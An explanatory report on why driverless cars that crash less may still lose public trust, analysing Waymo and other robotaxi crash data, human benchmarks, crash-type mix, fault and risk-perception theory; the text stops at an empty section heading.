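# Accident mix, accident count and public trust in driverless cars

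## The question: can fewer crashes still mean less trust?

A driverless car does all the driving on a trip, with no human at the wheel. The public mostly encounters these cars as robotaxis, which carry passengers for hire. In the United States, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes the most detailed safety data. Tesla also runs robotaxis in parts of Texas, and Amazon's Zoox runs them in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Waymo puts its serious crashes at 95% below the human level, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Public opinion is moving more slowly. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) describes a public that may be warming to the cars, although many people are not ready to give up the wheel completely.

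One proposed reason for the gap is that driverless cars crash less often, but some of their failures come in situations that any attentive person would handle. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, predicts that people will judge each crash by whether they would have avoided it themselves, and that companies will get almost no credit for the crashes their cars prevent. Koopman (2024) had already presented the idea in conference slides, with the line "Stories matter more than statistics". Koopman supports the prediction with cases rather than measurements.

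### Driverless cars and driver assistance

Many ordinary cars can now steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches while a human watches the road, which engineers call driver assistance. The usual scale for automation, from the standards body SAE, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses this scale in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes. At Level 2, the system can handle steering and speed together, but the human must stay fully engaged in driving. A Level 3 car drives itself in some circumstances, with a human ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, needs no such human as long as it stays within its limits. A Level 5 car would have no such limits.

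According to PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), anyone using driver assistance is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues judge by responsibility instead, so a car is not autonomous if someone in it, or watching it remotely, could be blamed for a driving mistake that leads to a crash.

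Driver assistance and automated driving are easy to confuse, which affects the evidence on trust. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, notes that many of the scariest headlines come from cars that still require a human at the wheel. NHTSA acknowledges on its crash data page that companies reporting under earlier versions of the order sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, and the reverse. People who lose trust in robotaxis after reading about a driver-assistance crash are not reacting to how driverless cars fail.

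### Safety, trust, blame and acceptance

The accident count is the number of crashes of a given severity over a given distance. The definition must include severity because NHTSA's order treats any impact that causes damage, injury or death as a crash, so a dented bumper and a death each count as one. It must also include distance, but the order does not require operators to report their miles, which leaves what Slotkin calls "a numerator with no denominator".

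Measured safety, meaning the crash and injury rates taken from records, also depends on the human benchmark used for comparison. This benchmark is the number of crashes human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, show how a careless benchmark can mislead. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times the death rate per mile of the safest, so a fleet that kept to the safest roads could look five times better than human drivers on the most dangerous ones without driving any better. Hancock, in *Are autonomous cars really safer than human drivers?*, made a similar complaint about early self-driving data, much of which came from good weather and multi-lane highways.

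The accident mix is the share of crashes of each type, and it can shift even when every type becomes rarer. Suppose a fleet cuts intersection crashes from 50 to 5 and front-to-rear crashes, in which the front of one vehicle hits the back of another, from 20 to 10. Front-to-rear crashes have halved, but their share of the combined total has risen from 29% to 67%. Crash type is also a poor guide to how forgivable a crash looks. An easy error is a failure in a situation that observers think an ordinary attentive driver would handle. A front-to-rear crash might be an easy error by the driverless car, or a distracted human might have driven into the back of the car.

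Perceived safety is how safe people say or believe the cars are. In December 2025 a power failure knocked out traffic signals across a third of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections to wait for confirmation from remote staff. None crashed and nobody was hurt, but videos of the stranded cars spread and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Slotkin takes the episode as proof that being safe and feeling safe are different. The episode illustrates the difference well, but Slotkin's essay gives no poll from before and after. People also judge the cars against an inflated view of their own driving. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, a very large majority of consumers wrongly think they drive better than a self-driving car.

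Trust is harder to define. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, describe it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust in this sense influences whether the person relies on the machine but does not determine it. Another common definition, from the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, is a willingness to be vulnerable. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, connect the two definitions with a model in which a person compares how trustworthy the system seems with how risky the situation seems, and becomes willing or unwilling to rely on the system. For driverless cars, that means willingness both to ride in one and to share the road with one.

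Terminology varies between studies, so a result about "trust" may concern something else. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) treats perceived safety as a synonym for psychological safety, and trust as one of its components. Measurements suggest that perceived safety and trust should be kept separate. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment on pedestrians, 81.5% of participants believed that self-driving cars improve safety and intended to use them, but only 36% fully trusted the cars' behaviour in operation. These participants were probably not typical of the public, since 78% also reported a good understanding of the technology. In *Wait or cross?* (2026), pedestrians who had more trust in automated trucks accepted smaller gaps when deciding whether to step out in front of them, and perceived risk accounted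 for the whole effect of trust.

Blame is how far people hold a driver, machine or company responsible for a crash. By July 2026, on Slotkin's account, driverless Waymos had been in crashes that caused two deaths and one serious injury, and the Waymo was not at fault in any of them. In one, a driver doing about 98 mph set off a chain reaction that reached an empty Waymo. Such crashes add to the number involving driverless cars but give people little reason to blame the car. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, objects that companies rely too heavily on not being at fault. If another driver runs a red light and the driverless car has time to stop but doesn't, the other driver may get the blame, but the driverless car could still have avoided the crash.

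Acceptance covers both whether people use the cars and whether governments permit them to operate. Either can change without a crash. The US transport department has told developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes federal work, prompted by mishaps, on rules for how driverless cars behave on the road. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that a ride can go badly wrong for passengers without the car hitting anything. Some opposition has nothing to do with safety. Slotkin writes that fear of job losses is among its loudest sources in several cities.

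### Three claims in one

The easy-errors explanation contains three claims, each of which could be false while the others are true.

1. The mix has changed: easy errors make up a larger share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes.
2. People weigh some failures more heavily than others: if two crashes do the same harm, they react worse to the easy error.
3. That weighting changes trust, use or permission to operate.

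If most of the remaining crashes turn out to be humans running into driverless cars, the mix has changed, but easy errors have little to do with it. People might also find a foolish mistake more irritating than an ordinary one but still choose their ride on price. And because people react to the crashes they hear about, a few widely shared videos could persuade them that the mix has changed when the records show no change.

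Koopman imagines a country where all cars are driverless and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman expects the public to be appalled, and that seems right. But the case combines a vulnerable victim, a broken law and a mistake that no careful driver would make, so the outrage would not show which of these caused it. A fair test of the easy-errors explanation has to vary how easy the situation is to handle while keeping the victim and the legality of the car's behavior the same.

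### How heavily must an easy error weigh?

It is tempting to say that people care about the kind of crash "as much as" the number. An invented example gives the phrase a precise meaning. Human drivers cause 100 injury crashes over some distance. Driverless cars cause 20 over the same distance, of which 12 are ordinary crashes and 8 are easy errors. Give each ordinary crash a weight of 1, and each easy error a weight of *w*. The driverless total equals the human total when

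12 + 8*w* = 100, so *w* = 11.

The easy errors of driverless cars outweigh an 80% fall in the number of crashes only if people treat each one as more than 11 times as bad as an ordinary crash causing similar injuries.

The break-even weight is 1 plus the number of crashes avoided divided by the number of easy errors, here 1 + 80/8 = 11. If only 2 of the 20 crashes were easy errors, it would rise to 41. If all 20 were, it would drop to 5. As the cars avoid more crashes or make fewer easy errors, people have to weight each easy error more heavily to cancel out the gain.

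The example favors human drivers by giving all their crashes a weight of 1, even though they also make mistakes that an attentive driver would not. Suppose 4 of their 100 crashes are such easy errors, and people weigh them as heavily as the driverless cars' easy errors. The equation becomes 96 + 4*w* = 12 + 8*w*, and the break-even weight rises to 21. If human drivers make 8 or more easy errors over that distance, no weight can offset the fall in crashes, because the driverless cars are then no worse on easy errors and far better on everything else. The explanation would then work only if people judged a machine's easy error more harshly than a human's, which is a separate hypothesis.

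Koopman's thought experiments also imply break-even weights. The fall from 40,000 deaths to 10,000 gives a weight of 4, so in predicting outrage, Koopman is in effect guessing that people would weigh those deaths more than four times as heavily as ordinary ones. In a more extreme case, with a break-even weight of 1,000, deaths fall from 40,000 to 40, but all 40 are horrific and of a kind a human driver would never have caused. Koopman is less sure of the answer here and says the benefit might be large enough to make the outcome acceptable. Koopman and Widen imagine a smaller gain, in which deaths halve but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. A weight of 2 would cancel that gain.

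A weighted sum assumes that people give some weight to avoided crashes. On Koopman's strongest wording they give almost none, so the 100 human crashes drop out of the comparison and even a small weight on easy errors can produce distrust. Koopman softens this elsewhere, suggesting that people may become more forgiving once the cars are demonstrably 10 or 100 times safer on deaths. That makes the idea testable, since it implies that a large enough fall in the crash count would eventually outweigh the easy errors. Koopman also rejects any single weighted score for deciding whether cars are safe enough, and prefers a set of minimum requirements that a car must meet separately. Here *w* only describes how people react. The sum also leaves out events with no crash, such as the San Francisco stoppages, which may reduce trust without adding anything to either side of the equation.

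No single kind of evidence is likely to give a value for *w*. Crash records can supply the 100 and the 20, and detailed accounts of each crash may help in judging which were easy errors, but the records contain no public reactions. They also contain little data on the worst outcomes. Koopman and Widen put the US death rate at about one per 74 million miles, so at the national average there would be about three deaths in the 220 million miles that Slotkin reports for Waymo. Psychological theory can give reasons to expect *w* to be above 1, but it can't show how far above.

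Vignette experiments, in which people judge short scenarios that differ in one controlled detail, come closest. They can show whether *w* is above 1 by holding the injury constant and changing only the difficulty of the situation. But badness ratings can't show how large *w* is, because a crash that scores 6 out of 7 is not twice as bad as one that scores 3. To estimate *w*, researchers would have to ask how many ordinary crashes people would accept to prevent one easy error, or vary the number and kind of crashes together until people had no preference. Experiments on blame need a further step, because someone can hold a company responsible and still take its rides.

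Surveys reach far more people and can track opinion over time, but a single rating of how safe the cars seem combines crashes, stalled cars and whatever else the respondent has heard. Wisniewski and colleagues also warn that what people say about trust often conflicts with what they decide. Real incidents show actual decisions, but several things usually go wrong at once. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman whom a human driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permits, but the suspension doesn't show how much the car's error and the omission each contributed to the decision.

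## Crash records: which crashes driverless cars avoid and which remain

Crash reports show which kinds of crash remain and, in many cases, which vehicle hit the other. They don't record whether an attentive driver would have avoided the crash, so they can't show on their own whether the easy-errors explanation is right.

### How crashes get into the records

Driverless car companies report their crashes to NHTSA under its standing general order, and California has required similar reports from companies testing on its roads since 2014. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds about $1,000, and many don't report even then. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers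 fund.

Companies report far smaller bumps than private drivers do. Until NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order in 2025, a robotaxi scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a reportable crash. The damage thresholds for companies and private drivers are now closer, but companies still have more to lose by failing to report, and their cars carry expensive sensors that make a light knock costly. Waymo estimates on its safety data page that in 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, no vehicle's velocity changed by as much as 1 mph.

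A raw count of crash reports therefore makes robotaxis look worse than they are, and it grows with the fleet. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the service expanded, but that the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor.

To compare the two sets of records, researchers have to exclude the minor crashes that no human would report. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did this by hand for IIHS. They took the federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, along with cases that involved no real crash, happened off public roads or had no automation engaged. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each of the remaining 736 crashes. For example, they answered yes if an airbag had gone off, and probably no if someone complained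 of pain but then left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard.

Waymo avoids most of this sorting by limiting its headline figures to crashes with a reported injury or a deployed airbag, all of which the federal order requires companies to report.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo starts from state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven. It counts only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles.

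The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. A collision between two human-driven cars adds two vehicles to the human figures, whereas a collision between a robotaxi and a human-driven car adds only one to the robotaxi figures. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi's rate with the 1.9 instead of the 3.3 would make it look nearly 1.8 times as bad as it is.

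Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for unreported crashes. By a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68. The corrected benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which implies a recorded rate of about 2.56. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 82% below the corrected benchmark and about 74% below the recorded rate, so most of the gap would remain without the correction. Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not fit its cities. It makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favors the human drivers.

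Crash risk also depends on place. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, and rates also differ within each city. Waymo therefore divides its service areas into small map cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. If they split their miles evenly between the two, they average 3.5. A fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown is instead compared with a benchmark of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. This partly answers Koopman and Widen's complaint about fleets that look safe because they keep to safe roads.

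Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. A higher share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), even though some of the cars' sensors don't need visible light. Without that adjustment, it's hard to tell why. The cars may be worse at night, or they may do more of their driving then than people do.

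The benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for whether robotaxis reduce injuries on today's roads. It is less suited to the easy-errors explanation, because an easy error is one that an *attentive* driver would avoid. In other safety studies, Waymo's researchers compare their cars with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard. But nobody can work out the crash rate of such drivers without knowing how many miles they drive, and nobody knows that.

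### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's newest figures came out in late September, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). They cover 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars were in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, 82% fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle and 82% fewer that caused any injury. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

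Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected for human drivers. If that is an 82.12% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,024 and Waymo had about 183. The same calculation for serious injuries gives about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. These numbers are so small that two more serious crashes would have lowered the reduction from 95% to 91%. Waymo also marks a crash's severity as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, so the count of 3 could rise. Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo does not yet report them separately.

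The percentage reduction in more common crashes has barely changed as Waymo's mileage has grown. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported that after 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, Waymo's cars had been in 13 airbag crashes, 83% fewer than the expected 78. Waymo (2026) again reported an 83% reduction in March 2026, with 170 million miles of data, and Waymo (2026) reported 82% in June, with 220 million.

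Much of this evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, and critics have called for more independent evaluations, as Quartz noted. The IIHS study is the most useful independent evaluation so far. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly what Waymo finds. Its rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies' own descriptions of their crashes.

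### How the mix has changed

Waymo sorts crashes into types using the scheme in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. The table uses Waymo's newer counts of injury crashes, through June 2026. Waymo doesn't publish the shares, which are each count divided by the total for the listed types.

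| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Share of expected crashes | Share of Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 17% | 53% |
| Secondary (set off by an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | 6% | 14% |
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | 41% | 9% |
| Lateral (side contact) | 68 | 12 | 7% | 7% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 7% | 5% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 4% | 5% |
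| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 9% | 4% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 2% | 2% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 7% | 1% |
| Listed types together | 989 | 167 | 100% | 100% |

The listed types add up to about 35 fewer expected crashes and 16 fewer actual ones than Waymo's totals. Waymo's injury table has no rows for head-on and backing crashes, which probably explain the difference. If we divided by the full totals instead, front-to-rear crashes would be 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and intersection crashes 8%, so the shares would hardly change.

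The mix of crashes has changed. Intersection crashes fell by 96% and went from the largest group to a minor one. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%, so their share of the total rose from about a sixth to about half. Airbag crashes, which tend to involve harder impacts, show the same shift. Among the types listed for airbag crashes, intersection crashes fell from 56% of the total to 15%, and front-to-rear crashes rose from 13% to 43%.

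*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent study of all US operators, found differences in the same direction. Jang compared federal reports on driverless cars with a national sample of police-reported human crashes from 2021 to 2024. Because the study compared only the mix of crashes, it needed no mileage data and could include companies that publish none. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the companies' written accounts into the federal crash types. Jang then repeated the comparison under different definitions of a reportable crash and of a driverless car, and accepted only the differences that held under all of them.

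Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the driverless share was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was between 0.19 and 0.56 times. The crash types assigned by the language model matched the structured part of the federal reports only 74% of the time, but the model would have had to miss more than half of all turning crashes to erase that result.

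### Who hit whom

Waymo's table doesn't show which vehicle hit the other, so it can't tell us how many of the 88 front-to-rear crashes the robotaxi might have caused through easily avoidable errors.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Human drivers as a group must rear-end others about as often as they are rear-ended, since each such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Waymo's cars therefore rear-ended others about 0.09/0.60 = 0.15 times as often as they were rear-ended. Jang measured this ratio directly for all operators, in crashes with at least a minor injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, and got 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). Leaving out Waymo gave 0.14, although that estimate is based on few crashes.

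If Jang's ratio holds for Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, the robotaxi hit another vehicle in about 10 of them and was hit in about 78. The interval for the first number is 4 to 16. These are only estimates, because the ratio comes from a smaller, earlier set of crashes (2021–2024).

Waymo's airbag figures offer a rough check. Airbags mostly go off in hard front or side impacts, and rarely in a car hit from behind. In crashes where any airbag went off, about two-thirds of the vehicles in the human benchmark had one go off inside them, compared with about one in six Waymo vehicles. In most of Waymo's airbag crashes, the airbag went off in the other vehicle, which is consistent with Waymo's cars being hit more often than they hit others.

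From the start, the typical driverless car crash has been a hit from behind. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader, Eurich and colleagues, 2017) covers reports from September 2014 to March 2017, when test cars still had safety drivers. The most common crash was a conventional car running into the back of the test car. The test cars had a reported accident about every 42,000 miles, compared with roughly every 500,000 miles for conventional cars. Some of that gap exists because companies reported smaller bumps, but the figures show that a fleet can have a poor accident count even when other vehicles hit it in most of its crashes.

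The companies' accounts may also be biased in the cars' favor. In 26 crashes, the federal field for the point of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle. Jang's language model, given only the company's written description, produced the same classification in 7 of them, even though its instructions were to ignore fault and use the geometry of the contact. Jang therefore calculated the ratio of 0.12 from the contact field, not the descriptions. Teoh and colleagues had people read the same kind of descriptions, so their figure of 91% may be slightly too favorable to the cars.

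#### Could the cars be inviting the crashes?

A car can cause a rear-end crash by braking hard for no good reason, which is known as phantom braking. If driverless cars did this often, many of the 78 would be machine failures. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars struck from behind were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven ones, and saw no sign that odd driving was causing collisions. This check is limited because a car hit while braking sharply is still moving. The overall frequency of rear-end crashes is better evidence. If phantom braking were a large problem, Waymo's cars would get rear-ended more than human drivers do, but IIHS found that they get rear-ended less.

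The comparison is less reassuring for injury crashes. Excluding an estimated 10 in which a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead, Waymo's cars were hit from behind in about 78 injury crashes, barely fewer than the 84 or so implied by the benchmark. Waymo counts every alleged injury, which may inflate its total, but robotaxis may also stop when the driver behind doesn't expect it.

In some other crash types, driverless cars were stationary unusually often. When a driverless car collided with a vehicle crossing its path at an intersection, it was stationary in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars in the same position. In side-to-side contact between vehicles going the same way, the figures were 65% and 6%. Some of these driverless cars had presumably stopped in time and were hit anyway, while others may have stopped where a person wouldn't. The reports Jang analyzed don't distinguish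 between these cases.

#### Insurance claims

Insurance claims give another indication of responsibility, because in a liability claim one side demands that the other pay. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared third-party claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. In their first study, covering 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. In their second, covering 25 million miles, it had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when they compared Waymo with human drivers of newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, so modern brakes and sensors on an ordinary car explain little of the difference.

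Injury claims fell by 92%, and injury crashes by 82%. The two figures cover different periods and benchmarks, but taken at face value they mean that a Waymo in an injury crash is less than half as likely as a human driver to face a claim. That fits the evidence on which vehicle hits the other. Waymo helped to produce the claims study, a weakness it shares with much of the field. A claim also records who was asked to pay, which is only a rough guide to who could have prevented the crash.

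Waymo doesn't publish fault findings, on the grounds that fault is a legal question. As Koopman objected, a car can also be blameless and still miss a chance to avoid a crash. Waymo's simulations of human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, give some idea of how often a blameless car would still crash. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The cars' real crashes may be harder to avoid than these simulated ones.

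### How many of the remaining crashes could be easy errors?

None of these studies rated how easy each of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been to avoid, but the crash counts narrow the possible answers.

Running into the back of the vehicle ahead, and hitting something or leaving the road with no other vehicle involved, usually involve a mistake that an attentive driver would not make. Human drivers would be expected to have about 84 crashes of the first type (half of 169 front-to-rear crashes) and 72 of the second, for a total of 156, or about 15% of their 1,024 expected injury crashes. A few of these will have had another cause, such as a burst tire. Waymo had about 12 crashes of these two types, roughly 7% of its 183. On this rough measure, crashes caused by easily avoided mistakes are fewer for Waymo and make up a smaller share of its total.

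The measure could miss other kinds of easy errors, such as failing to yield to a pedestrian. But even if every Waymo injury crash counted as an easy error, except the 78 or so in which someone drove into the back of the Waymo, the total would be about 105. That is still fewer than the 156 for human drivers, a figure that leaves out every bad left turn and every pedestrian hit by a distracted driver. However, 105 would be 57% of Waymo's injury crashes. The records therefore make it very unlikely that Waymo has more easy errors per mile than human drivers, but they leave open whether easy errors make up a larger share of Waymo's injury crashes than of human drivers'.

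The break-even weight from the previous section can now use real numbers, again with every human crash given a weight of 1:

- with 12 easy errors, 1 + 841/12 ≈ 71
- with 105 easy errors, 1 + 841/105 ≈ 9

People would have to treat a robotaxi's easy error as 9 to 71 times as bad as an ordinary injury crash for such errors to cancel out the benefit. Human drivers would make an estimated 156 easy errors over the same distance, so no weight would be high enough unless people judged machines more harshly than human drivers or paid little attention to the count.

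The IIHS study's lead author, Teoh, makes a similar point in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Human drivers sometimes run off the road into trees, which Waymo's cars have never done, and Teoh describes the cars as "getting into less egregious types of crashes".

### Results that point the other way

The best-known finding against driverless cars comes from a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding in *Nature Communications*. According to Jang, the study used 2,100 crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance and 35,113 crashes of human-driven cars to compare the odds of an accident in matched conditions. The automated cars were less likely to crash in most situations, but they were 5.25 times as likely as human-driven cars to crash at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

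The study mixed driverless cars with cars that a human was supposed to be supervising, the confusion described in the previous section, so its results may not apply to today's robotaxis. If they did, they would be good evidence for easy errors, since most people can turn a corner or drive at dusk. The turning result is also hard to reconcile with later records, in which Waymo's intersection crashes fall by 96% and crashes from turning across traffic make up a small share of all driverless crashes. Jang points out that the two studies were designed to answer different questions, so one doesn't strictly refute the other. The dawn and dusk result is harder to dismiss because Waymo's public tables don't break crashes down by light. The IIHS finding about darkness suggests that such a breakdown is needed.

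Jang also found two problems in the federal data that can make the mix of crashes seem to change when it hasn't. One is that companies often tow a robotaxi after a minor bump, because it can't carry on driving itself until someone has checked it. Across all the reports, only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159. If every tow is treated as a sign of a serious crash, driverless cars have 10 times the human share of backing crashes and twice the human share of sideswipes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, there were no backing crashes, and sideswipes fell to about a third of the human share.

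Comparing injuries can also mislead because many robotaxis have nobody inside to hurt. Just over half of the driverless cars in Jang's data had no passenger when they crashed. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 were driven without a passenger. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 66% of those with a human driver, 44% of those with a passenger in the driverless car and 14% of those with an empty driverless car. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes.

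Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Since airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, empty cars can't explain much of the overall fall. They could still distort the mix of crashes, because an empty robotaxi that hits a pole will usually injure no one and so won't be counted in the injury table. But Waymo had no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would have had 54. At the lower threshold of a police-reportable crash, IIHS found that single-vehicle crashes fell by 85%, so Waymo's cars do still sometimes have minor ones.

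### Tesla, Zoox, Baidu and Cruise

Nearly all of this evidence concerns Waymo because, according to IIHS, no other company voluntarily discloses its mileage. The federal data includes other companies' crashes but not the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates.

IIHS counted 10 police-reportable Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024, including any with a safety driver on board. Without mileage, it is unclear whether the count is low because the cars are safe or because the fleet is small. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in 2025, after the IIHS study period ended. Jang collected federal reports up to August 2026 but compared crash types only through 2024, when the national sample of human crashes ends. Baidu runs its robotaxis mainly in China, where NHTSA's order does not apply, and they appear in none of these comparisons.

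Cruise's crash record is the best reason not to assume that other fleets match Waymo. IIHS found that Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared both companies with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less per mile than the human drivers did, while Cruise's crashed significantly more.

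### Failures that never become crashes

Waymo's benchmark comparison includes only crashes in which something touched a Waymo that was in traffic. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the company may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but the comparison leaves it out. This exclusion is reasonable because police records don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash either, but it removes some cases where the robotaxi's behavior may have been the problem.

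A larger group of failures do not cause a crash. In a July 2026 letter to the industry, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, described driverless cars that had driven into active emergency scenes and others that had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in May because they could drive onto flooded roads, and recalled nearly 3,900 in June because they could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving. Most drivers would know not to do any of these things. They are easy errors by the definition used here, and much better examples than anything in the injury table, where a human driver has typically hit a robotaxi from behind.

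## Theories of why the kind of failure might affect trust

Waymo's cars very probably make fewer easy errors per mile than human drivers. Easy errors can therefore explain distrust only if people judge a machine's mistake more harshly than a person's, or pay little attention to how many crashes there are. Psychologists have proposed reasons why people might do either. Most of their theories are older than robotaxis, so applying them to driverless cars means extrapolating from studies of nuclear power, airbags and forecasting software.

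### Perceived risk and signal value

Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its size. By that measure, 100 accidents that each kill one person are as bad as one accident that kills 100. Paul Slovic, the psychologist who wrote *Perception of risk* (1987), studied how people without training in risk analysis judge hazards. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* describes research on some 90 activities and technologies, in which people dreaded nuclear power and saw it as involuntary, uncontrollable, unknown and potentially catastrophic. Cars kill far more people each year but raised few of these concerns.

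A driverless car falls somewhere between the two. One crash rarely kills many people, but passengers can't control the car, the technology is unfamiliar, and pedestrians never agreed to share the street with it. If dread causes distrust, crashes that hurt people outside the car should damage trust the most, because those people had no choice about the risk.

Slovic's work also supplied the idea of signal value, which is how far an accident suggests more trouble to come. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) gives the example of a train wreck, which may kill many people but cause little wider alarm because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause great alarm if people conclude that nobody fully understands or controls the technology.

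Signal value is the best reason in this research to expect easy errors to matter. If a car drives into a stopped truck in broad daylight, people may wonder what else it can't see. They learn much less from a crash that no driver could have avoided. A study of ordinary cars supports this. Slovic, MacGregor and Kraus (1987), in *Perception of Risk from Automobile Safety Defects*, asked people to rate the kinds of defect that lead to recalls. The ratings could be reduced to two scales: how uncontrollable the damage would be, and whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the defect. A defect's position on these scales was closely associated with how risky people thought it was and whether they would buy from the same company again. If a company sold a car that couldn't handle an everyday situation, people would presumably think it could have foreseen the problem.

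### Social amplification and news coverage

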